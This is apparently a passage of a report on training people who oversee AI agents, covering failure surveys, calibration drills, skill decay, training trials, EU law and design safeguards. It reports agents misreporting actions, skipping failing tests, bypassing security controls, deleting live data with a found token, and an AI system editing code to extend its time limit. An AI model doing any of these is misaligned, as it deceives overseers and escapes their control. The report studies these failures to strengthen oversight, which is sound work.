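Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Beyond Accuracy* that people's mental models of an AI depend on how simple its error boundary is, how random its errors are and how many features the task has. Players learned a boundary more easily when it involved few features and the AI always failed in the cases it covered.

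AI agents are hard to learn by this standard. The replays in *ReplayRCA* showed that the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in another from an identical starting point, so an overseer who sees an agent migrate a database correctly learns only that it sometimes can. Agents also do far more varied work than sorting coloured shapes, and overseers may get feedback weeks later or never.

Developers could spare users some of this learning. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system and then tell users how it performs on particular groups of cases. For an agent, such a description might be "often runs commands on the wrong server when two have similar names". It is less clear which kinds of error people learn most easily, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI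 errors.

### Which failures users of agents have met

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected failures from people who already use agents. They used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They left out plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They found 6,623 cases and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups:

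| Group | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | The agent keeps running without getting anywhere | 29.0% |
| Adherence failure | It departs from a plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | It does something consequential without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norm violation | It gives in to the user against the evidence | 6.8% |
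| Exposure of information | It reveals customers' names to an outsider | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimization | It skips the failing tests so that the rest pass | 1.9% |

People post about what annoys or alarms them, so these shares do not show how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had encountered each kind of failure.

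Fifteen of 17 people had seen an agent give in to them despite the evidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen one expose private information. How often people had encountered a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

Before reading any scenarios, the participants had tried to recall a failure of their own. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and together these covered 14 of the 23 categories. An instructor who asks overseers what can go wrong will therefore get a much shorter list than the group could give from experience, and showing them examples first should help.

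People who had not experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it 0.48 points less noticeable, on a five-point scale, than people who had experienced it. This fits the idea that experience teaches people what to look for, but participants were only rating written scenarios, not trying to spot failures. The difference could also arise without any learning, because people know about a failure only if they noticed it. Someone whose agent switched off a security check without telling them may sincerely answer that this has never happened to them.

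Across the 23 categories of failure, the more serious people rated a category, the less noticeable they tended to rate it (a correlation of −0.61). Overseers are unlikely to learn about serious, hard-to-notice failures from ordinary work, which is a reason to deliberately include them in training.

People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that they could deal with it, or just become used to it. The ratings don't show which, but a record of how often these people's judgements turn out to be right could.

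### A calibration drill

Calibration is the match between how sure a person is and how often that person is right. The following drill is an untested example of how overseers could practise it, using saved runs that the instructor knows to be sound or faulty:

1. The overseer reads the goal and the agent's final report, then writes down the probability that the run is sound.
2. The overseer checks the run in the usual way and writes down a second probability.
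3. The instructor reveals the answer and scores both forecasts.

The first forecast depends on what the overseer knows about the agent and how far they trust it. The second also depends on how confident they are in their own checking. If the second forecasts score no better than the first, the checking has not improved their forecasts, even if it felt thorough.

The Brier score for one forecast is:

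(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the run is sound and 0 if it is faulty, and lower scores are better. Suppose an overseer says "90 percent" for each of ten runs, but only six are sound. Each sound run scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each faulty one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Here is how other forecasts for the same ten runs would have scored:

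| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for every run | 0.33 |
| 50% for every run | 0.25 |
| 60% for every run | 0.24 |
| 80% for five runs, of which four are sound, and 40% for the other five, of which two are sound | 0.20 |

The confident overseer would have scored better by saying "50 percent" every time without reading anything. Saying "60 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose which runs to check. The last overseer scores best because the forecasts also separate the safer runs from the riskier ones.

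The square matters. If a share q of the runs is sound and the overseer always says p, the average score works out as:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part does not depend on the forecast, so the overseer gets the lowest score by honestly setting p equal to q. Without the square, the penalty would be the distance between forecast and outcome. If six runs in ten were sound, forecasting 60 percent would bring an average penalty of 0.48 and forecasting 100 percent only 0.40, so the drill would teach people to exaggerate.

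Overconfidence of this size changes decisions. In the earlier example of a payment run that is costly to interrupt, stopping was worthwhile when the chance of a fault was above 25 percent. An overseer who is 90 percent sure that each run is sound puts the chance of a fault at 10 percent, and so lets every run continue even though 40 percent are faulty.

Ten runs are enough to expose a gap as wide as that between a 90 percent forecast and six sound runs. If 90 percent were the right forecast, six or fewer of the ten runs would be sound only about 1 percent of the time. But eight or fewer would be sound about 26 percent of the time, so it takes many more runs to tell a slightly overconfident person from an unlucky one.

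The score also barely penalizes small errors in confidence, which matter when faults are rare but do serious damage. Suppose 97 percent of runs are sound and the overseer says "99 percent". The error adds only (0.99 − 0.97)² = 0.0004 to the average score. But if stopping is worthwhile above a 1.6 percent chance of a fault, as in the earlier example, this overseer wrongly lets the agent continue. The drill can correct people who are far too sure, but it can't teach them to distinguish a 1 percent chance of a fault from a 3 percent chance.

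As with the other drills, trainees need to know that faults are rarer in ordinary work than in the drill. Overseers could also make the same forecasts for a sample of real runs that a colleague later examines closely.

### When a new version makes the map out of date

Everything an overseer has learned about an agent's failures can go out of date when its developer releases a new model. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI system's predictions about elderly patients. A new version is right 98 percent of the time instead of 95, but, unknown to the doctor, its errors are now in predictions about elderly patients.

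They tested this in the game with Marvin. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. Players earned more when the new version made no new kinds of error, but when it did, they earned less than players whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn where it failed.

Players can lose most of their earnings if their knowledge of when Marvin fails is out of date. Suppose that Marvin used to fail on blue squares, 20 percent of the objects, and now fails only on a different 15 percent. A player who still computes the answer for every blue square accepts correct advice on 65 percent of objects and wrong advice on 15 percent. That earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, down from 3.2 before the change, even though Marvin has become more accurate.

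Bansal and colleagues measure such changes with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained pairs of simple prediction models on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. The second model in each pair had far more training data and performed better overall, but the compatibility scores were only 40 to 76 percent. Developers can raise the score by penalizing new errors during training, though a large penalty reduces accuracy somewhat. In a later paper, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

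These were small models from 2019, but the ways AI agents fail also seem to change. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, adherence failures fell from 31 to 21 percent of reported cases over 18 months, while termination and resource failures grew as a share. Part of the change may come from users giving agents longer tasks. Either way, an overseer who learned in early 2025 to watch mainly for ignored instructions would now be watching for the wrong thing more often.

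The lesson on responsibility has the advantage of staying true after every update. DeGuzman makes a similar point about cars, whose limits can change when manufacturers update the software remotely.

An organisation that uses agents usually can't retrain the model, but it can measure compatibility by running the old and new versions on the same set of test tasks. Suppose the old version completed 40 of 50 tasks, and the new one completes 34 of those 40 and nine of the other ten. The success rate has risen from 80 to 86 percent, but the compatibility score is 34 / 40, or 85 percent. The six tasks that used to work and now fail are the ones to show overseers before they start using the new version. Agents' results vary from run to run, so each task needs several attempts with both versions. Otherwise, some of the six failures may be due to chance.

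Overseers should also start a new record of forecasts with each version of the agent, because the first few overconfident forecasts about a new version would barely change a good average Brier score from the old one.

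## How skills fade and how often to practise

An overseer's skills fade even if the agent never changes, and two of them can fade separately. The work skill is the ability to do the agent's job by hand, and the takeover drill is the practised routine of stopping the agent, checking the situation and deciding what to do. An engineer at the shop who rehearsed the drill last week would stop the deletions quickly, but might no longer remember how to copy customer records without an agent. If a colleague who still moves databases by hand took over instead, they could copy the records but might lose several tables while looking for the stop command.

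Ordinary work with an agent does little to maintain people's skill at doing the job themselves or at stopping the agent in an emergency, because the agent does the job and rarely needs an emergency stop. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that process operators would lose skills this way, and researchers have since tested whether pilots, doctors and programmers do.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

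In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer.

The pilots could still handle the aircraft. When they flew an arrival without either system, they strayed off course in 1 of 48 cases. They missed their speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble after breaking off a landing, missing the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one hand-flown condition.

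The researchers then took away the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and what comes next. Fifteen of the 16 pilots still tuned the older radio equipment correctly. But seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot made no such error in the whole exercise.

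The researchers also secretly switched off the warnings that identify failed instruments, then made three instruments show false readings:

| False reading | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who compared other instruments | Pilots who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Heading | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

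Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they were worse at working out what it was. The airspeed result makes their performance look better than it was, because 15 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off, and eight of them triggered it four or more times.

Pilots who said they sometimes practised such puzzles in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

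Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers think pilots may keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. But people who concentrate poorly might make more errors anyway, and a correlation among 16 pilots can't show which explanation is right.

The experiment also tested each pilot only once, so it can't show that any skill had faded. Diagnosing a false altimeter may always have been harder for them than holding a course. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others, which Casner and colleagues describe, gives stronger evidence that skills fade. People learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. They had kept most of their skill at reading instruments and moving the controls, but had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as remembering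 procedures and picturing the aircraft's position. Overseeing an agent is mostly this kind of thinking.

### How fast skills fade without use

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on how well people perform a skill after a period without using it. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months. An overseer who returns to a drill after half a year may therefore be nearly as fast as before but make more mistakes, which a test that only timed the response would not detect.

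An earlier version of the analysis, Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, predicts the average loss in standard deviations:

| What researchers measured | 3 months without use | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| A mix of both | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.07 |

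The 0.72 loss in accuracy after six months means that a person who was average at the end of training now performs at the 24th percentile of the newly trained group.

These predictions are rough. Almost half of the 493 intervals Tatel found were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months, so the figures for 12 and 24 months rest on few studies. The length of the interval explained only about 5 to 15 percent of the variation between results, which means some skills fade much faster than others.

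The analysis covers only skills that involve physical movement, such as steering or surgery. If thinking skills fade faster, as they did in the 1971 experiment, the table overestimates how well people retain the ability to diagnose a failed agent run.

### Doctors after three months with AI

Pilots lose practice over years, but a study of doctors found a change within months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without the AI.

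Nineteen doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) in the three months after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors might find less. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI.

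With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced, although the AI should have raised it. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

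Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did almost half of their examinations without it, so they had plenty of practice. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing things out, and the researchers propose lower motivation and focus as an explanation. Extra practice might not help much with that. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies need to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy.

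### Programmers who learned with AI help

The evidence from programming comes from a randomised experiment on how people learn a new skill, rather than how an existing one fades. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI chat assistant for help or for the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

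The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI did not make people significantly faster.

The experiment assigned AI access at random, so it shows that access reduced what people learned, but not that programmers lose skills they already have. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the gap between the groups might shrink or grow over the following months.

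How people used the AI may matter too. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require even less thought from the user, but they did not test one.

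The result matters most for takeovers when an overseer has never done the agent's job. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring findings about aircraft handling assume that pilots first mastered it. Someone who learns database work by watching an agent may have little skill to maintain.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs like this:

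1. The agent does the work, so the overseer has fewer occasions to look for evidence and build up knowledge.
2. The overseer's skill and attention decline, and they rely more on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
3. They approve faulty work.
4. Developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent. It learns to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which weakens the checking further.

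This position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for the first two steps is mixed. It includes the colonoscopy study and *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), which draws on workshops and interviews in radiation oncology and shares an author with the position paper. It also includes recordings of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, which are weak evidence of whether someone can still repair a database.

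Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply, reasonably, that supervising an agent is more demanding because it takes actions instead of just returning results. But as evidence that people are already struggling, they cite two personal blogs and an anonymous Reddit post. They cite neither Shen and Tamkin's experiment nor the one on 747 pilots, both of which would have been better evidence.

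According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments repeatedly find that people do no better, or do worse, once the AI is taken away, but this does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower progress among most users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams.

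The first step of the argument is therefore plausible, especially for beginners, but the second is less certain for experts. The fourth step is a hypothesis, which the paper calls a "potential" feedback loop.

The proposed countermeasures fall into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction | The overseer writes down a decision before seeing the agent's |
| Design of decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work, then presents all of it for review |
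| Monitoring | The organisation plants errors, and a miss leads to a break or retraining |
| Training | Overseers regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload | Overseers take compulsory breaks and share long jobs in shifts |
| Roles | Nobody approves work whose approval benefits them |

The authors acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. Regular work without AI is the most direct way to keep skills from fading, but the authors don't say how often people need it.

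### What aviation rules leave out

US aviation rules limit how long pilots can go without practice. As Casner and colleagues summarised them in 2014, pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, as long as they carried no passengers. The limit was six months for flying on instruments, which takes more thought.

A limit on inactivity misses people who are busy but out of practice. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, mostly with automation. An overseer who runs agents all day can also be out of practice, so a rule for overseers should count the hours they spend doing the work themselves.

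Many airlines also let pilots switch off the automation occasionally to practise, but 14 of the 16 pilots never or hardly ever flew without both the autopilot and the flight director. Permission alone doesn't achieve much, so an organisation that wants its overseers to practise has to set aside time for it.

### Choosing an interval

Short sessions spread over time usually teach more than one long session. Donovan and Radosevich (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, combined 63 studies and found an average advantage of 0.46 standard deviations for spaced practice. This means the average person who spaces their practice does better than about 68 percent of those who don't. The benefit varies with the task and the length of the gaps. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) note that reviews have found a benefit from spacing for both verbal memory and skills.

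Suppose a company can spare six hours a year to drill each overseer in takeovers. It could use those hours for one long session or for a half-hour session every month. With monthly sessions, no overseer goes more than a month without practice.

Tatel's estimates for accuracy give a rough idea of how far more frequent practice reduces skill loss. If each session fully restores the skill, the loss by the next session is 1.18 standard deviations with yearly practice, 0.48 with quarterly practice and about 0.33 with monthly practice. Moving from yearly to quarterly practice therefore removes about 60 percent of the loss, and moving on to monthly practice removes much less.

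These intervals are a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested them on overseers:

| What to practise | How often | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent and checking that it has stopped | Every month, for a few minutes | It is quick to practise, and a delay can be very costly |
| A full takeover of an unfamiliar failing run | Every three months | Longer gaps cost much more accuracy |
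| Part of the agent's job, without AI | Every week or two | Thinking skills seem to fade fastest, and the agent otherwise does all the work |

The work done by hand should include finding and fixing a fault, because the programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind on that task. The shop's engineer, for example, could work out why two record counts differ.

An organisation can adjust the intervals between practice sessions using its own results. Each session should begin with a run that overseers attempt without a reminder or warm-up, because people relearn quickly and later runs would hide what they had forgotten. The instructor should score accuracy and speed separately. If a group's first scores are well below its scores at the end of the previous session, the interval is too long.

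None of the experiments on agent overseers discussed so far retested people months later. A trial could train overseers together, then randomly assign them to a first retest after one, three or six months. Half of each group would keep doing some of the agent's job by hand in the meantime, to test whether this also helps people remember the takeover drill.

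## A training programme for agent overseers, and the case for relying on design instead

Each exercise described so far trains one part of a takeover. A full programme would combine them, starting with exercises in which mistakes have no consequences and ending with surprise drills during ordinary work. The following programme is an untested proposal that draws on the experiments with drivers, pilots and students, and on exercises that software companies run for their engineers.

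### Five parts of a programme

| Part | What overseers do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Learn their responsibilities, the stop command and the five-step check | A common starting point |
| Replayed runs | Judge saved runs, some faulty and some sound | Many different faults in a short time |
| Simulator | Take over from an agent that is working on a copy of the real systems | Repairing damage while the clock runs |
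| Live drills | Meet planted faults without warning during ordinary work | Noticing a fault while busy with something else |
| Debriefing | Compare what they believed with what happened | Correcting the reasoning behind a good or bad result |

The instruction can be short, since warnings alone achieved little in the Berlin experiments. The replayed runs can follow the drill schedule, and overseers can also write down forecasts, as in the calibration drill.

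People can learn from replays when to stop an agent, but in a simulator they can also practise the repair. The shop could set up a copy of its database with invented customers and an agent that has begun to delete the old tables. The engineer then has 20 minutes to stop the agent, find the copied records and move them somewhere safe before a simulated nightly wipe. Three minutes in, the instructor phones as a customer asking why the website is down.

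The simulator must have no route to the real systems. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that let it delete live data. The simulator should therefore contain no working passwords or tokens, and its network should block connections to live databases, email and payment services.

An agent won't make the intended mistake on demand, so software can replay the recorded actions of a failed run on the copy, giving every trainee the same fault. If the trainee corrects the agent and hands control back, a real agent can continue from there. The instructor could instead set a trap, such as two servers with nearly identical names, but a good agent may avoid it.

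For the debriefing, the instructor can draw up a timeline from the logs and the trainee's notes. Here is an invented one:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The name of the test database appears in the log |
| 0:50 | The engineer notices it |
| 0:55 | The engineer gives the stop command |
| 1:15 | The agent stops |
| 6:00 | The engineer realises that the wipe will destroy the copies |
| 14:00 | The copies are safe |

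Practice could shorten the 50 seconds before the engineer noticed the name, but the company needs a better stop command to shorten the 20 seconds that the agent took to stop. At one table every five seconds, the agent could delete four more in that time.

After the first course, practising at the intervals suggested earlier would take each overseer about 31 hours a year. This assumes 5 minutes a month on the stop command (1 hour a year), an hour every three months on a full takeover (4 hours) and an hour every two weeks on work without AI (26 hours). Most of that time goes on work that the company needs anyway.

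### Exercises that software engineers already do

Engineers on call for a large website have a similar job to someone running several agents. They do other work until something breaks, then have to repair a system they weren't watching. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* is about training its site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep the company's services running. It recommends giving trainees contained but realistic breakages to fix with the real tools, and warns against leaving their first repair until they are on call. It also recommends that trainees shadow the engineer on call and read reports of past failures.

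Google's teams also role-play disasters in an exercise called Wheel of Misfortune. According to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, one way to run it is to re-create real past incidents. A team that oversees agents could re-create its own failed runs.

Google also disrupts its own services on purpose. According to slides from Google, its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) dates to 2006 and tests people and procedures as well as software. The reason for it, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, is that the severity and time pressure of a real emergency make missteps worse and force people into risky decisions on incomplete information.

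In the early days of DiRT, Google found some tests too risky to run. It used them to decide what to fix, and has since dealt with many of the risks. Planning a drill can therefore be useful even if nobody runs it. A team that finds it too risky to practise restoring its database should improve its backups first.

The slides list faster recovery from incidents as an aim of the exercises, but that is not evidence that the exercises achieve it. On-call engineers usually respond to an alarm, so these exercises are a better model for teaching diagnosis and repair than for teaching people to notice silent failures.

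### How to test the programme

A trial would randomly assign overseers to the programme or to a comparison group. The comparison group should spend the same number of hours supervising the same agent on ordinary work. Otherwise, any benefit could come from the programme group's extra time with the agent. The rehearsal experiment with new drivers also had this problem.

Driving researchers have a standard test that such a trial could partly copy. In *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022), drivers go through 12 simulated takeovers in about 15 minutes, with 8 seconds for each. They may have to move left or right, cross one lane or two, and brake first for a car coming up behind. Four of the 12 takeovers require no lane change, so a driver who swerves by reflex makes a mistake. The obstacle and the other cars appear only at the moment of the takeover request, so drivers can't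 prepare by glancing up early.

The researchers designed the test to compare displays, but its principles also suit training. They also tried giving drivers 5.5 seconds but went back to 8, because drivers had to react so fast that they might not have had time to understand the situation. A test for overseers should likewise leave enough time for a proper check, or it will mostly measure reflexes.

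In a test of the programme, each overseer could watch eight new runs, seven sound and one faulty. Some of the sound runs should look odd. The faulty run should differ from person to person, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually easy fault. Three months later, everyone would take a second test with new runs.

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | The share of faulty runs that overseers stop for the right reason |
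| False alarm rate | The share of sound runs that they stop |
| Time to hold | From the first visible sign of the fault until the agent has stopped |
| Quality of the repair | How much of the work the overseer saves, with points off for new damage |

The people who score the repairs should not know which group an overseer belongs to.

Average time to hold can be misleading because it leaves out overseers who never stop the agent. Suppose 28 of 100 untrained overseers stop it, taking 20 seconds on average. In a trained group of 100, 28 are equally fast and another 23 take 40 seconds. The average rises to 29 seconds, so the training appears to make people slower, even though its only effect is that more of them stop the agent. Researchers should instead report the share of the whole group that had stopped the agent by a given time. After one minute, that would be 28 percent without training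 and 51 percent with it.

### How many people a trial needs

These two percentages are the first-round and second-round results from the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Suppose that researchers want to detect an improvement of this size, with one fault per person. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

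Here p₁ and p₂ are the hit rates without and with training. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent, counting differences in both directions. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With 0.28 and 0.51, the result is:

n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.2499) / 0.0529 = 67

A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 70 people per group, or 140 in total. Smaller improvements require far more:

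| Hit rate without and with training | People per group |
|---|---|
| 28% and 51% | 70 |
| 28% and 40% | about 240 |
| 28% and 35% | about 690 |

Most of the training experiments described so far were much smaller. Schömig and colleagues consider ten people per condition reasonable for economic reasons, but acknowledge that a proper sample-size calculation usually calls for more. A trial with ten overseers per group, each facing one fault, would detect a rise from 28 to 51 percent only about one time in five. Schömig and colleagues' own test gets more information from each person by averaging over many takeovers.

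Testing each person on more faults would reduce the number of people needed here too, but not proportionally, because someone who catches one fault is more likely to catch the next. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between two results from the same person, using six faults per person instead of one would cut the number needed to (1 + 5 × 0.2) / 6, or one third, of the original, which is about 24 people per group. But to keep faults as rare as one in eight runs, each person would have to watch 48 runs instead of eight.

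The trial also has to detect a rise in false alarms. With 70 people per group and seven sound runs each, each group has 490 sound runs. That is enough to detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent, which takes about 435 per group if the decisions are independent. They won't be entirely independent, because some people are more cautious than others, so a few more sound runs would be safer.

Researchers must also allow for people who don't come back. Only 18 of the 44 KLM pilots answered NLR's questionnaire after two months. At that response rate, a trial would have to start with about 170 people per group to have 70 at the retest.

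A doctoral project on how fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust affect people who oversee AI agents may show which working conditions the trial should include. According to RC Trust's *What happens to human oversight when AI Acts more and more Independently?*, Sofiia Hutsal began the project in November 2026.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires both suitable design and trained overseers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products.

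Design comes under Article 14. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers can, as appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
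- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last point requires more than a stop command, because an agent that halts with a table half deleted or half a payroll paid is arguably not in a safe state.

Article 26 covers training and applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. Deployers must suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would provide material for replayed runs where data protection law allows it. Neither article specifies how much training is enough or how to test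 whether it worked.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. A system already on the market by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products if other EU rules protect people equally well. It cannot limit Article 26 this way, so the duty to use trained overseers would remain.

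The shop's migration agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the shop is in the EU, Article 4 would still impose a weaker duty, because it covers AI systems in general. Since the 2026 amendment, organisations must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course might satisfy this duty without preparing anyone to take over from a failing agent.

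### The argument for better design

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, argues that companies too often treat the user as the safety mechanism. To step in effectively, an overseer must know enough about the agent, see its work clearly enough and have enough control over it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers concentrated on ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglected to help users understand the agent and see its work. Users may then be blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

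Training can do little about a bad display. In one example, researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to check the answer by reading the log.

A better display can make such a check possible at a glance. Passi and Singh watched a biology laboratory test agents on videos of walking fruit flies. When a fly walks, its left and right legs swing alternately, so a researcher plotted the two movements as coloured lines. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong in the analysis. But a display like this helps mainly with the errors its designer anticipated. The plot can still look plausible if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, an easy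 mistake when moving data between two programming languages.

Passi and Singh still want organisations to provide time, training and staff for oversight, and to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or order a rerun. Authority matters because an overseer may recognise a failing payment run and still hesitate if only the finance director may stop it. Their evidence comes largely from fieldwork in one laboratory, and they did not measure whether their recommendations improve oversight. Passi also co-wrote the position paper with Mitchell and the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the three works are not independent.

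Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, is more sceptical about human review. He told The Register that it isn't necessarily the "gold standard", as quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes more of the interview, in which Brandwine says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but soon do "a poor job". He compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms because most are false.

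In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which supports Brandwine's argument. But both concern repeated approvals, so they apply less to someone who steps in a few times a year after regular practice. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents and would benefit if customers dropped human checks that slow the agents down.

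Amazon's alternative combines automatic safeguards, narrow permissions and complete logs. Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it acted for, so a person remains responsible without approving every step. That may encourage people to set agents up more carefully, but logging does not restore a database that an agent has deleted.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon also introduced extra checks by senior engineers after incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The extra checks don't necessarily contradict Brandwine, because a senior engineer who reviews a few important changes may stay more alert than someone who approves hundreds of commands.

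### What design can replace

| Design change | How it helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Halts the agent at a set limit, with no human reaction time | A single disastrous command, or slow damage below the limit |
| Reversible actions | Give people hours or days to notice a mistake | Payments, sent emails and faults that nobody notices in time |
| Fewer approvals | Leave people with only the riskiest requests to read | Risky actions that the system sorts as harmless |
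| Second checking system | Reviews every action without getting tired | Faults that look harmless, or that depend on what the user really wanted |

In the shop, an automatic stop after three deleted tables would have saved eight of the eleven. But the agent must not be able to change the limit. Passi and Singh describe a test by the company Sakana AI in which a research system called The AI Scientist responded to a time limit on its experiments by trying to edit the code to extend the limit.

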